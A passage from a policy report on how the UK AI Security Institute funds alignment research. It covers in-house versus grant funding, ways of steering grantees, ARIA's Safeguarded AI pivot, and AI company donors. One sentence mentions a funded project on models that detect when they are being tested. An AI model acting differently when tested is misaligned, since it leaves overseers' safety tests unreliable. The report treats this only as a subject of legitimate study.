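In-house research can attract partners too. The UK government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At face value, the full amount would bring the total to three times the public money, a higher multiplier than any in the table. But the credits only give access to the companies' own products, so they could not pay the salary of a theorist working on debate.

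### What the US National Institutes of Health suggests

Few public bodies have funded both outside and in-house research for long enough to compare the results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, is an exception. It has long spent more than 80% of its budget on researchers at universities and other outside organisations, and about a tenth on scientists in its own laboratories.

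*Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,600 in-house and 97,000 outside projects funded between 2009 and 2019. For each dollar, the outside projects produced more papers and citations. The in-house projects did better at producing work that later clinical research used, which is closer to the NIH's purpose.

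This fits the arithmetic above, since papers per dollar should be higher where researchers are cheaper. University scientists also need papers to win their next grant, while in-house scientists work for an organisation that cares about treatments. The comparison is limited as evidence about alignment because NIH's own laboratories have a research hospital next door, an obvious advantage in clinical work, and nothing quite like it exists for alignment theory. The nearest equivalent at AISI is early access to models. A fair comparison of AISI's options would therefore have to consider whether developers and regulators used the results, as well as the number of papers.

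AISI as a whole divides its money quite differently from NIH. The British share of the Alignment Project, spread over two years, would be roughly £5 million to £10 million a year, or 7% to 16% of a £66 million budget. For alignment research alone, the split may have been close to NIH's. A team of 15 would have cost about £3.3 million a year at the rate assumed here, while the entire Alignment Project fund provides about £13.5 million a year for two years. About 80% of the combined sum would then have gone outside the institute.

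### AISI's budget and the extra £120 million

The £10 million in the example is about 15% of AISI's annual budget, which its website gives as £66 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 spending plans gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion set aside for AI, and Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same years, it averages £60 million a year.

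In its October 2026 Budget, the government gave AISI a further £120 million (ITPro, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026), half as much again as the 2025 allocation. HM Treasury did not say over how many years AISI will spend it. If it covers the three financial years from April 2027, it adds £40 million a year, enough in principle for 180 more researchers at £222,300 each.

The Treasury said the money was for testing and research, in particular testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It did not mention alignment or grants. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that the announcement followed several security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The government presented the money as protection against cyber and biological threats. Much of it will probably go on staff and computing, because tests of unreleased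 models mostly need employees with security clearance and access to the companies.

Other demands on the same people are growing. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. AISI also has to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Alignment research would have to supply much of the method for the first of the four guardrails Burnham wants governments to agree on, which is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.

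A second fund as large as the first would take less than a quarter of the £120 million, even if no partner contributed. The AI Security Institute expects to run more academic grant programmes, but it has not said how much of the new money will go to them or whether any of it will be for alignment.

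## Steering research that other people carry out

Grants buy more research time than AISI's payroll does, partly because university researchers accept lower pay in return for choosing their own questions. A funder that wants particular questions answered must either pay researchers to give up some of that freedom or find people who already want to work on those questions.

A funder can choose among proposals but can't fund a project nobody proposes, and most researchers propose something close to what they already do. Once the work starts, the grantee knows more about it than the funder does and can describe a change of direction as a refinement of the plan. An institute that does the research in-house has these problems too, but it can reassign its researchers.

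### When direction is worth paying for

Economists have modelled the disadvantages of this control. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) explains why it can make sense to do early research in universities even when a company could own the results. It defines a university as an employer that promises to let scientists choose their own work. A company can't make that promise believable, because its owner could still steer the work, for example by buying laboratory equipment that suits only one kind of experiment.

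In their model, a scientist receives an unfinished idea and can work in one of two ways. The practical way has a probability p of taking the idea to its next stage, which is worth V. The other way may be more interesting but does not advance the idea. The scientist prefers the practical way with probability α, and nobody knows the preference before hiring. Another job would pay R, and the scientist would give up z in pay to avoid working in the way they like less.

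- A free scientist accepts R and does the practical work with probability α. The expected gain is αpV − R.
- A directed scientist always does the practical work but will dislike it with probability 1 − α, and so asks for R + (1 − α)z. The expected gain is pV − R − (1 − α)z.

Direction is better if (1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV > z. The scientist's likely preference doesn't affect the result because direction only matters when the scientist would rather do something else. In those cases, the employer gains pV and has to compensate the scientist for z.

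The rule favours direction late in a line of research, when success is close and valuable. Early on, V is small because all the later steps could still fail.

For example, the pay figures used earlier were £50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and £110,000 for a Level 5 employee at AISI. If the whole difference is compensation for lost freedom and α is one half, z is £120,000. Suppose the late-stage problem is to build a monitor for a model that a company is about to release, with a 40% chance of success and a value of £2 million. The early-stage problem is to prove a theorem about debate, with a 10% chance of success and a value of £1.1 million.

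| | Late: the monitor | Early: the theorem | Early, with side discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the practical work (pV) | £800,000 | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| Expected value of other work | £0 | £0 | £50,000 |
| Gain from a free researcher | £350,000 | £5,000 | £30,000 |
| Gain from a directed researcher | £690,000 | £0 | £0 |

The last column reflects an extension of the model in which scientists who stray from the project have a 5% chance of finding an idea worth £1 million that opens a new line of research. An employer that directs its scientists now loses these discoveries as well as paying the premium, so direction is worthwhile only if pV exceeds £170,000.

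Without side discoveries, the case for freedom is weak. On these figures, a free researcher is the better choice and worth paying for only when pV is between £100,000 and £120,000. The premium is probably overestimated as well, since Level 5 staff are usually more experienced than postdocs. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers that found a pay difference of roughly 20–30%. At 25% of a £50,000 salary, z would be only £25,000, and directing the research would be the better choice whenever the work was worth funding at all.

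The simple condition leaves out some factors that favour freedom. Some scientists would refuse a directed job at any salary, and supervisors cost money. If a university already pays a researcher, a funder gets their time almost free. When researchers cost less, a funder can also support more of them. In one of the paper's examples, a project has eight stages and academic pay is zero. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities and has a 7.8% chance of completing the project. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company hires only about two scientists for the second stage.

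For alignment, the model's most doubtful assumption is that the employer knows which work is practical. In another version, the employer has to spend effort to find out and otherwise leaves the scientist alone. More effort is worthwhile when the result is more valuable. A manager at AISI can learn whether a monitor catches a known attack. But if nobody can tell which of two theorems matters, the manager may choose no better than the theorist would, and the premium would then be wasted.

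The model also suggests a cheaper way to steer research, which is to offer a small reward for practical work. This will persuade the scientists who only slightly prefer something else, but a reward large enough to persuade everyone would usually cost more than employing them. A call for proposals on a chosen subject works much like the small reward, so it should mainly attract people whose work is already close to the subject.

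### How far money moves researchers

Evidence from medical research fits this prediction. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) examines who entered these competitions and what they published before and after. Scientists decide whether the chance of a grant is worth the trouble of changing their work, so Myers could estimate from their choices how much money they would want for a change of a given size. A scientist would want about $4 million for a 30% change, a common distance between earlier work and a new topic. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large.

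Whether researchers respond to a funding call depends much less on the money than on how close the call is to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A draft abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) estimated that even a fairly small shift in research direction required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

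Myers compared the winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but who missed out because of the NIH's budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the funder's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) nonetheless finds that the productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than make up for the extra cost.

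The dollar amounts probably don't apply directly to alignment. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff, while a complexity theorist mostly needs time to read. But academics in both fields risk losing their standing with the colleagues who judge their work. The Alignment Project's grants usually go no higher than £1 million, so it couldn't expect to turn many established scientists into full-time alignment researchers.

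AISI's solution was to pose questions close to researchers' existing work. An economist who answers its call can go on doing economics, with an AI system in place of the bidder or employee. AISI therefore pays for a smaller change in what researchers do, but the fund is limited to questions that fit an existing discipline. It is harder to keep the effect from fading. Grants of up to two years will end by about 2028, and without another round many of the newcomers may go back to their old subjects.

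### Open and specified calls

A funder also has to decide how precisely to describe what it wants. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time, with the same review process. In conventional competitions, it asked for a specific technology, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

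*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Reviewers ranked the applicants, and the budget determined how many won. The paper could therefore compare companies just above and just below the cutoff, which were likely to be similar apart from the award.

| Outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
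|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| Later patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further awards from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

Open awards achieved this with about $50,000 each, a third the size of conventional awards. They attracted younger companies, but that doesn't explain the whole effect, because they also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional calls. Among conventional calls, the less specific ones led to more patents. Openness probably helped because companies knew of useful technologies that the Air Force hadn't thought to ask for.

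That reason applies to alignment too, perhaps more strongly, because AISI's staff can't know every method in economics or physics that might help. The repeat awards also suggest that if AISI had asked only for proofs about its own debate protocol, the same few groups would probably have answered every time. But much of the Air Force result depends on markets. The companies were adapting products they already sold or hoped to sell, and investors were ready to back them. Nobody but AISI would buy a theorem about debate, so an open call can't rely on commercial demand to select the useful ideas.

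The open calls also involved some steering. Companies chose the technology, but a winner had to show that its product was feasible and find a part of the Air Force that might buy it. This let potential users decide whether the product was worth having. AISI could similarly ask each grantee to find an engineer at a developer, or a tester at the institute, who would use the result.

Tolerance for failure may matter as much as the choice of topic. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people for long periods, lets them change direction and forgives early failures, while the NIH reviews projects more often against agreed aims. The Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored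 more new subjects. But the institute selects scientists with outstanding records, so the study is weak evidence for how newcomers to alignment would do with the same freedom. The Alignment Project's grants, with their short terms and regular reports, are much closer to the NIH's model.

### Published problem lists

The list of research questions is a funder's first and cheapest chance to steer. It influences even people who never apply, and it can save them from guessing what would be useful. Writing it takes skilled staff, because a vague list gives researchers no direction and a badly chosen problem can occupy a good researcher for a year.

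UK AISI required applicants to the Alignment Project to name the priority area their proposal mostly addressed, and it preferred proposals that fitted its priorities. But its two overall challenges, preventing dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them, cover nearly all of alignment research, so the list steered research mainly through its examples.

Ten of the 60 funded projects give a rough idea of the result. These are projects that the funders or the researchers' institutions publicised, and four of them are Canadian, so the sample isn't random. The classification is a judgement based on the published descriptions.

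| Project | Subject | Challenge it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and Morris | Incentives and memory in the oversight of AI | Preventing dangerous actions |
| LawZero | A system that proposes and checks hypotheses | Both |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | A more predictable training method | Designing safe systems |
| Van Roy | How training produces misaligned systems | Designing safe systems |
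| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Data on people's honest preferences | Designing safe systems |
| Kong | Correcting a model after release | Designing safe systems |
| Jin | Guarantees for groups of agents | Either, depending on the guarantee |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that detect tests | Indirectly, through better tests |
| Jiang | Estimating rare failures | Indirectly, through better tests |
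| Kahn | What models learn from physics data | Indirectly, through basic science |

Seven of the ten address one of the challenges directly. The other three would help researchers measure or understand AI systems, which both challenges require. None is about debate, although the list covered it in unusual detail. The full set may include some that are, and AISI's own researchers were already working on debate. But the sample suggests that the examples didn't lead everyone to choose the problem that staff favoured.

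The Alignment Project's researchers also seem to have stayed close to their own expertise, as one would expect from Myers's results. Kahn, for example, is still simulating physics. This isn't a fault if alignment is new to them, since AISI wanted this kind of expertise.

A list can go out of date while projects based on it are still running. A revised list can influence anyone who reads it, but it has little effect on funding until there is another call. CIFAR's co-directors had similar power over research in Canada when they chose to begin with known and emerging risks.

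### Sponsors who reshape proposals

A research sponsor can give more precise direction than a list does, because the sponsor can respond to a particular idea. Suppose a statistician proposes to estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice, using a random sample of conversations. The sponsor might point out that the worst cases would come from people trying to provoke them, and suggest including deliberate attacks in the sample. The project would cost about the same and be much more useful.

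Steering disrupts a researcher's work least at the proposal stage, when nobody has been hired and changing the question means rewriting a few pages. Six months later, the same change could waste a doctoral student's work.

Applicants may agree to changes they don't believe in. A researcher whose sponsor suggests adding an experiment on language models may add one to win the grant, even if it weakens a good theoretical project. Keeping sponsors off the final panel, as AISI did, doesn't remove this pressure, because applicants may reasonably assume that the panel shares the sponsors' preferences. Sponsors could record which changes they suggested and which the applicant rejected, to check whether rejecting a suggestion affects the chance of an award. If it doesn't, applicants can safely reject suggestions they disagree with.

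### Milestones and stopping rules

After the award, a funder steers mainly through the reports it requires and its power to stop paying. UK AISI planned to use the period when applicants were refining their proposals to decide how often it would monitor each project, based on the milestones and how much help the sponsor needed to give. Its staff would also check the final report to see whether the project had achieved all the agreed outcomes.

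That check is reasonable for a benchmark or a piece of software, but for a theorem it encourages researchers to promise only what they already know how to prove. A better milestone is a question that the team can answer either way. For example, a team that hopes to prove a result about debates with four levels could agree to deliver, by month six, either a proof for two levels or a counterexample. AISI would learn something about the safety case for debate from either one.

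The same milestone can trigger a stopping rule. If the team finds a counterexample, the grant could pay for three more months for it to write up the result and help its staff find other work. Both sides would know this from the start, so stopping wouldn't look like a punishment. Without a rule, a sponsor who has spent a year talking to a friendly and competent team may find it hard to recommend ending its grant, and the team has little reason to admit that the idea has failed.

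A funder can also build stopping points into the awards. For £6 million, it could give 20 teams £100,000 each for six months and then £500,000 to each of the best eight. The same money would otherwise pay for about 13 awards of £450,000. Phasing lets the funder test more ideas and change priorities between phases without renegotiating awards. But the first phase would favour teams that already have staff.

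### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives a single programme director much more power to steer research than AISI's fund does. The director writes a thesis about what is possible, funds outside teams to test it, and can revise the thesis while they work. The teams stay in universities and companies, so this arrangement falls between a grant fund and an in-house team.

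ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build what he called a gatekeeper, an AI system that uses mathematical models of the world to check what other AI systems propose to do. For a power grid, a gatekeeper might let an AI controller act only with a proof that the risk of a blackout would stay below an agreed limit. ARIA originally described the programme as having three parts: mathematical tools and languages, machine learning, and real-world applications.

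ARIA closely directed even the theory part of its programme. It funded at least 18 teams to work on it, in fields from category theory to neural network verification. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the intended output was a single dissertation-length document defining the languages that the rest of the programme needed. AISI, by contrast, expects separate results from each of its 60 projects.

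For the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA planned to pay several groups for about four months to write full proposals for a new organisation, and then choose one. DevelopmentAid's June 2025 listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, gave a budget of £18 million for a single founding team, almost a third of the programme's total.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately, which Dalrymple hadn't realised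 was possible. The chief executive agreed soon afterwards.

ARIA next changed the applications part, dropping a planned second call for projects on physical systems and moving the focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the programme's assumption that companies might not release dangerous dual-use AI openly had turned out to be wrong. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

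*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, adds a political reason. The programme had aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but a timely international consensus had become less likely, so it gave priority to making society more resilient. The £18 million went to the tools because AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme now has two parts, tools and applications, and has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

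| | Original plan | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that AI can work under mathematical guarantees, and build support for gatekeepers | Let AI agents model and verify critical systems, and strengthen society's resilience |
| Tools | Languages for models, specifications and proofs | The same, with a wider scope and the £18 million |
| Machine learning | One new organisation, £18 million | Cancelled |
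| Applications | Physical systems that depend on software | Cybersecurity first, other systems later |

No committee of reviewers could have changed a programme so quickly. The reasons were good, since a public funder shouldn't spend £18 million on a job if commercial models will soon do it for free. But the change rested largely on a few people's forecast about AI, and nobody outside ARIA had to approve it. It also hurt applicants, because several groups had presumably spent months preparing to compete for money that none of them could win.

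The programme also moved further from alignment. Proving an operating system secure limits what a misaligned model can do with it, which is one way of preventing dangerous actions, but does little to make the model behave well. Ammann accepts that the programme's results still depend partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are, and lists this among the open questions.

Despite this freedom, ARIA steered mostly by choosing not to make the next award. Projects from the first applications call could run to their planned end, and a few could receive extensions. The handover to Ammann did not change the contracts or objectives of the teams working on the tools. AISI could therefore copy the useful part of ARIA's method without rewriting its grant agreements, if it held calls often enough. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a rolling call in the sister programme on trust between AI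 agents, with awards every quarter, some of which are meant to fill gaps that earlier projects have exposed.

### The case for a loose grip

All these instruments depend on the funder having some idea of what will work. In alignment, experienced researchers disagree about which methods are promising and even about how difficult the problem is. A funder that steers hard may therefore lead all the researchers it funds to repeat its mistakes.

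How a funder spreads teams across approaches can change the odds of success, as an invented example shows. A funder can support ten teams. It thinks its favourite approach has a 30% chance of being sound and nine others have a 10% chance each. A team working on a sound approach succeeds half the time. If all ten teams work on the favourite and it is sound, at least one will almost certainly succeed, so the overall chance of success is 30%. If each team tries a different approach, and the approaches' chances of being sound are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 46%. Putting every team on the favourite would be the better choice only if it had at least a roughly 50% chance of being sound.

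Researchers who choose their own work don't necessarily choose different things, though. Aghion and colleagues assume that scientists at the same stage all prefer the same kind of work, because some research is more fun. AISI's alignment team similarly complained that people choose elegant or easily tested problems and neglect the rest. If eight of ten independent researchers pick the same fashionable method, the funder gets little variety by leaving them alone.

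This is a reason to control the mix of projects more than the work within them. A funder that decides it has enough proposals on one method can give the next grant to a weaker proposal on a neglected one, without knowing which approach is right. It only needs to know what others are already funding, which a government institute with good contacts can find out. Researchers can make their own choices within each project.

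Directing research becomes more valuable once an approach starts to work. If training models with debate succeeded on small tasks, AISI would need people to repeat the result on larger models, look for exploration hacking and write the safety case. These tasks are fairly predictable, several are dull, and leaving one out could make the rest useless. Hiring staff or contractors to do them would make more sense than waiting for academics to propose them.

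### Signs of too much and too little steering

When a funder steers too hard, the first signs appear in the applications. Applicants from different disciplines begin to use the funder's phrases and propose the same experiment. The best specialists stop applying or ask for much more money. An AISI official could check for this by asking a few strong researchers who read the call why they didn't apply. Another sign is a rising share of awards to previous winners, as in the Air Force's conventional calls, although this can also mean that a few groups are better.

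If 60 teams doing exploratory research meet every milestone during their projects, that is a warning sign that they promised too little or stopped reporting failures. Sponsors should also hear things that surprise them, because a grantee who only ever confirms what the alignment team thought adds little for the money.

Too little steering is easier to miss because everyone is happy. Researchers may keep doing what they did before and mention alignment only in the introductions to their papers. A funder can test this roughly as Myers did, by comparing a grantee's papers from before and after the award with the aims of the funding call. It can also ask its own staff which decision or test has changed because of a project. If a sponsor can't name one after a year of monthly calls, nobody is steering the project, unless it is a long-term bet, which the funder should have recorded as such.

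A portfolio that clusters on methods other funders already support is another sign of weak steering, as is never having ended a grant early or extended one. The clearest evidence is whether researchers stay in the field after their funding ends, but it comes late. In Myers's data, scientists took four to five years to drift back to their old work. AISI won't know until about 2030 whether the economists and physicists it recruited have stayed.

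## Taking grant money from AI companies

AISI sets the Alignment Project's research agenda but doesn't provide all the money. Four of the project's backers are technology companies. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop models that AISI tests. The others are Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose parent company is a major investor in Anthropic.

### Who gave what

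| Company | Joined | Contribution | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources | None |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | A grant | $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Unspecified funding | None |

On the day of the launch, Anthropic offered its computing resources in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project* (2025). The AI Security Institute now lists paid access to commercial models as a benefit for grantees, and some of this probably comes from Anthropic. When the UK government welcomed the two companies that joined later, it gave a figure only for OpenAI.

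OpenAI's grant is about a fifth of the £27 million total. If that total also counts the AWS credits at their full value, OpenAI and AWS provided up to 39% of it, and contributions from Microsoft and Anthropic would raise the companies' share further.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also joined the coalition in February, helps administer OpenAI's grant. An intermediary can keep a donor's staff away from the people who choose the projects. But the terms of the grant don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI paid everything at once or could withhold a later instalment.

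The companies gave different reasons for joining. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was urgent to understand increasingly intelligent systems better. AWS said its credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test models. OpenAI gave the fullest explanation in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which argues that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but have no lasting advantage in many other kinds of useful work. OpenAI therefore wants outsiders to pursue ideas unlike its own, in case today's main methods stop working as models improve.

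This is a good argument for outside research, and Irving made a similar one after leaving AISI. The companies also have commercial reasons to contribute. They can use any alignment method that works, and supporting a government safety fund is good publicity.

### What partners can see, score and use

OpenAI says its money does not "influence the existing process" for selecting projects and only pays for more of those that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since AISI had written the call before OpenAI joined, and applications had been closed for five months when the company announced its grant on 19 February. OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects at the average award, so the fund could have supported roughly 48 without it.

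However, the fund's rules allow more influence than OpenAI says it used, because partners may score applications by their own criteria. AWS and Anthropic, partners from the start, don't seem to have made a public statement like OpenAI's. They may never have scored a proposal, but applicants had no way of knowing whether they did.

Applicants also had to let UK AISI "and partners" process the data in their forms. These expressions of interest described unpublished ideas, and AISI didn't specify which partners would read them. The form required partners to follow data protection law, but that law protects personal information, not research ideas. A researcher who planned to look for hidden flaws in Anthropic's models might reasonably have wanted to know whether Anthropic would see the plan.

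The rules on intellectual property are less worrying. The Alignment Project's licence to use grantees' work is non-exclusive, so if AISI passed a new safety method to OpenAI, a competitor could still use it. A company that funded the same project directly could have asked for exclusive rights.

Publication is less secure, because AISI made no general promise about it. DSIT's standard agreement defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the parties develop during the funded work, unless it is already public. It also shortens the notice for ending a grant without fault from three months to 30 working days. Partners can use their own agreements, with different terms. DSIT's terms are probably ordinary precautions for a government department, and neither gives the companies any power, but a researcher with an embarrassing result about a donor would want a firmer promise.

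### Company ties on the advisory board

The seven advisers have no published role in choosing projects, but UK AISI says they guide the fund's "direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. The UK government listed him only as a professor and head of department at Carnegie Mellon University, but it disclosed that another adviser, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind, which is not one of the fund's backers.

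Kolter became an adviser months before OpenAI announced its grant, and there is no sign that his position had anything to do with it. His expertise in machine learning is a good reason to ask for his advice. But a fund should disclose ties like his seat on OpenAI's board, and adding this one to the list would have taken one line.

### How donors can influence a fund without interfering

Suppose a drinks company pays for obesity research on the condition that it studies exercise, and leaves every other decision to independent scientists. Each study may be excellent, nobody falsifies anything, and an inspection of any single grant would find no problem. But after ten years, doctors will know a lot about exercise and less than they should about sugar.

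An alignment fund could be biased in a similar way. AI companies benefit from methods that let them release more capable models with confidence. They benefit less from research on what evidence should stop a release, or from proof that a safeguard they all rely on doesn't work. Even if no company asks the fund to avoid these subjects, officials who hope for another donation may leave them out of the next call for proposals, and researchers who know who the donors are may not propose them.

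Some features of the Alignment Project's call would suit the companies. The project asked for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, told applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators, and referred them to lists of open problems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But there are innocent reasons for all of this. The companies know a lot about the unsolved problems, and a government that wants safe AI would ask for solutions whoever was paying. Judging whether the donors made a difference would require comparing the call with a similar one from a fund that took no company money.

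Donated computing credits can also affect what researchers do. A team with free access to one company's models will tend to run its experiments on them, even if the problem it is studying is worse in a competitor's models. The donor may also be able to see how the team uses the models, unless the terms prevent this. Credits also favour experiments over theory, because a mathematician who works with pen and paper has no use for them.

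### Evidence from medicine and computer science

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, because companies pay for many studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. For example, if half of the independent studies of a drug reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

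On most standard measures of bias, the sponsored studies were no worse than the others, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The difference may therefore come partly from choices made before a study begins, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. The review can't prove this, because companies may also pick more promising products to test.

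This evidence applies only partly to the Alignment Project, because OpenAI didn't design the projects or choose the researchers, and few of the publicised projects test a donor's product. The evidence is more relevant to experiments on the donors' models, where the result can depend on which model, version and kind of attack a team chooses.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) is closer to the worry about alignment research. It reviews 36 studies, mostly about health.

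- Nineteen studies compared research topics and showed that companies tend to favour work on products and activities they can sell.
- Seven used companies' internal documents to show how they had reshaped whole fields by supporting topics that helped their legal and policy positions.
- Ten asked researchers about their experience, and most knew that sponsors could affect their priorities.

Many of these sponsors chose the projects themselves, so they could influence the research much more easily than donors to a government fund could. Still, the internal documents show that some companies deliberately used research funding to change what a field studied.

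There is less evidence about AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the funding was, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions.

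*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) looked at the topics of AI papers instead. It found that research involving companies covered a narrower range than purely academic research, concentrating on methods that need a lot of data and computing and paying less attention to the effects of AI on society. Much of this research was the companies' own, so it shows what they prefer to study rather than how their donations affect other people's work. If an alignment fund drifted towards its donors' interests, it would probably favour large experiments on current language models. The Alignment Project's call did the opposite, emphasising economics, complexity theory and other neglected disciplines.

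### The case for accepting the money

If AISI had refused OpenAI's grant, about 12 projects that had passed expert review would probably have gone without funding. Few other funders could have replaced the money, given how little philanthropies were spending on alignment when the fund began. OpenAI could have given the same money to universities directly, but then its own staff would have chosen the projects.

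The gain is large enough that a small bias toward the donors' interests would not cancel it. Suppose every well-chosen project is equally valuable and a project that mainly suits the donors is worth half as much. The 60 projects would be worth less than the original 48 only if more than 24 of them mainly suited the donors. If OpenAI would have spent half the money on similar outside research anyway, the limit falls to 12.

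The ten projects whose details are public don't suggest a tilt of that size, although they aren't a random sample. A faster training method would be commercially useful to the donors, but the Tübingen project on models that detect when they are being tested could show that the companies' own safety tests are unreliable. DSIT itself is paying for that project.

Pooling gives only limited protection against donor influence. With 16 backers, no single one can threaten the whole fund by leaving. But a pool balances donors' preferences only if they differ, and the four companies have much the same commercial interest in how alignment research turns out. The money is also not all in one pool. Partners can have their own scoring and grant agreements, and Canada reserved its share for Canadian researchers.

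Having civil servants select grants protects individual awards from donor influence better than it protects calls for proposals. The officials own no shares in the donors and would gain nothing personally from pleasing them. However, they may want the donors to give again, and they have more freedom to act on this when they write the next call than when they judge a proposal against published criteria.

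The invented example leaves out AISI's reputation. Ministers and foreign governments value AISI's tests because it doesn't depend on the companies it tests. OpenAI's money goes to outside researchers rather than to AISI, and even spread over two years it equals only about 4% of AISI's annual budget, so it gives AISI little financial reason to go easy on OpenAI's models. But public trust may not depend on how much money is involved or who receives it. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel in September 2026 after a Byline Times investigation. Those ties were with donors who had financed the AI companies, whereas the Alignment Project takes money from the companies themselves.

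Other critics worry about national control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, warned against depending too much on "foreign-owned tech giants". He was mainly talking about data and infrastructure, and his company competes with two of the donors. But his warning also applies to a fund whose experiments run on American companies' computers.

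### In-house research depends on the same companies

A government can't avoid this dependence by doing the research itself. AISI's in-house testing needs access to unreleased models, which companies give voluntarily. When the fund launched, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted whether voluntary coalitions could keep up while the most powerful systems were mostly privately controlled.

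Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AISI or the companies. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House asked both companies not to give AISI the models they launched on 22 September until US authorities had tested them. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Politico, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly's article appeared. The September launch was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model.

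AISI's dependence on AI companies for access to unreleased models is harder to remove than its dependence on their donations. The government could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million with less than 5% of the extra £120 million it gave AISI in October 2026, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company, or the company's government, refuses.

A company that provides both money and access could withdraw either, and the official who asks it for a donation may work next to the person who is about to publish a critical test result. But an institute can cooperate with a company without taking its money. The AI Security Institute has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is not among the fund's backers.

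Alignment theory is the part of AISI's work that depends least on AI companies, since the proof about debate didn't require access to an unreleased model. A government that wants some alignment research to be fully independent of the companies should therefore spend its own money on theory first, whether it employs the theorists or funds them elsewhere.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | Does the Alignment Project have it? |
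|---|---|
| Officials and independent reviewers select the projects | Yes |
| Checks for conflicts of interest | Yes, from the first stage, but the detailed rules don't seem to be public |
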